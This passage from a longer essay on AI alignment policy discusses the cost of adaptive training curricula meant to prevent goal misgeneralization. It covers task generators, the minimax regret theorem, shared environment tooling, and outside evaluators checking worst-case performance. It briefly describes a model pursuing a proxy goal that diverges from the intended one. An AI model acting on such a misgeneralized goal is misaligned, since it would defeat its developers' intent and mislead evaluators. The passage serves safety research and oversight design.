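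Programs that generate tasks, like those of Zeng and colleagues, avoid this cost, so a teacher could reject most of the tasks cheaply. But the programmer decides what can vary. A generator that changes the length of a list or the size of a puzzle can supply harder problems indefinitely without producing one in which the model's proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different answers.

A company that adopts only the rules that need little compute may still gain some protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that other adaptive methods could reduce goal misgeneralization to the extent that they promote training on distinguishing levels. Until someone tests this, a statement that a company uses an adaptive curriculum isn't evidence that the minimax regret theorem applies to its model.

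### Sharing the cost

Christiano's two responses suggest different ways to change the incentive. Shared tools reduce the engineering part of the tax, as the minimax and JaxUED libraries already do for small simulated tasks. For language models, the company Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments and pays bounties for new ones, including tasks from textbooks and AI research. This helps supply tasks, but a company would still have to build the tools that estimate regret and search for rare failures.

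Companies would find the tax easier to accept if requirements applied to every competitor, since none would lose customers by accepting it alone. Leike makes the same point about the lack of enforced, universal alignment standards. As a more limited step, the outside evaluators that Anthropic is willing to host could check how a model performs on its worst tasks as well as on average, and whether the company's filters removed tasks that people could solve but the model couldn't. The second check would require a log of rejected tasks and paying some people to attempt them, but no additional training.
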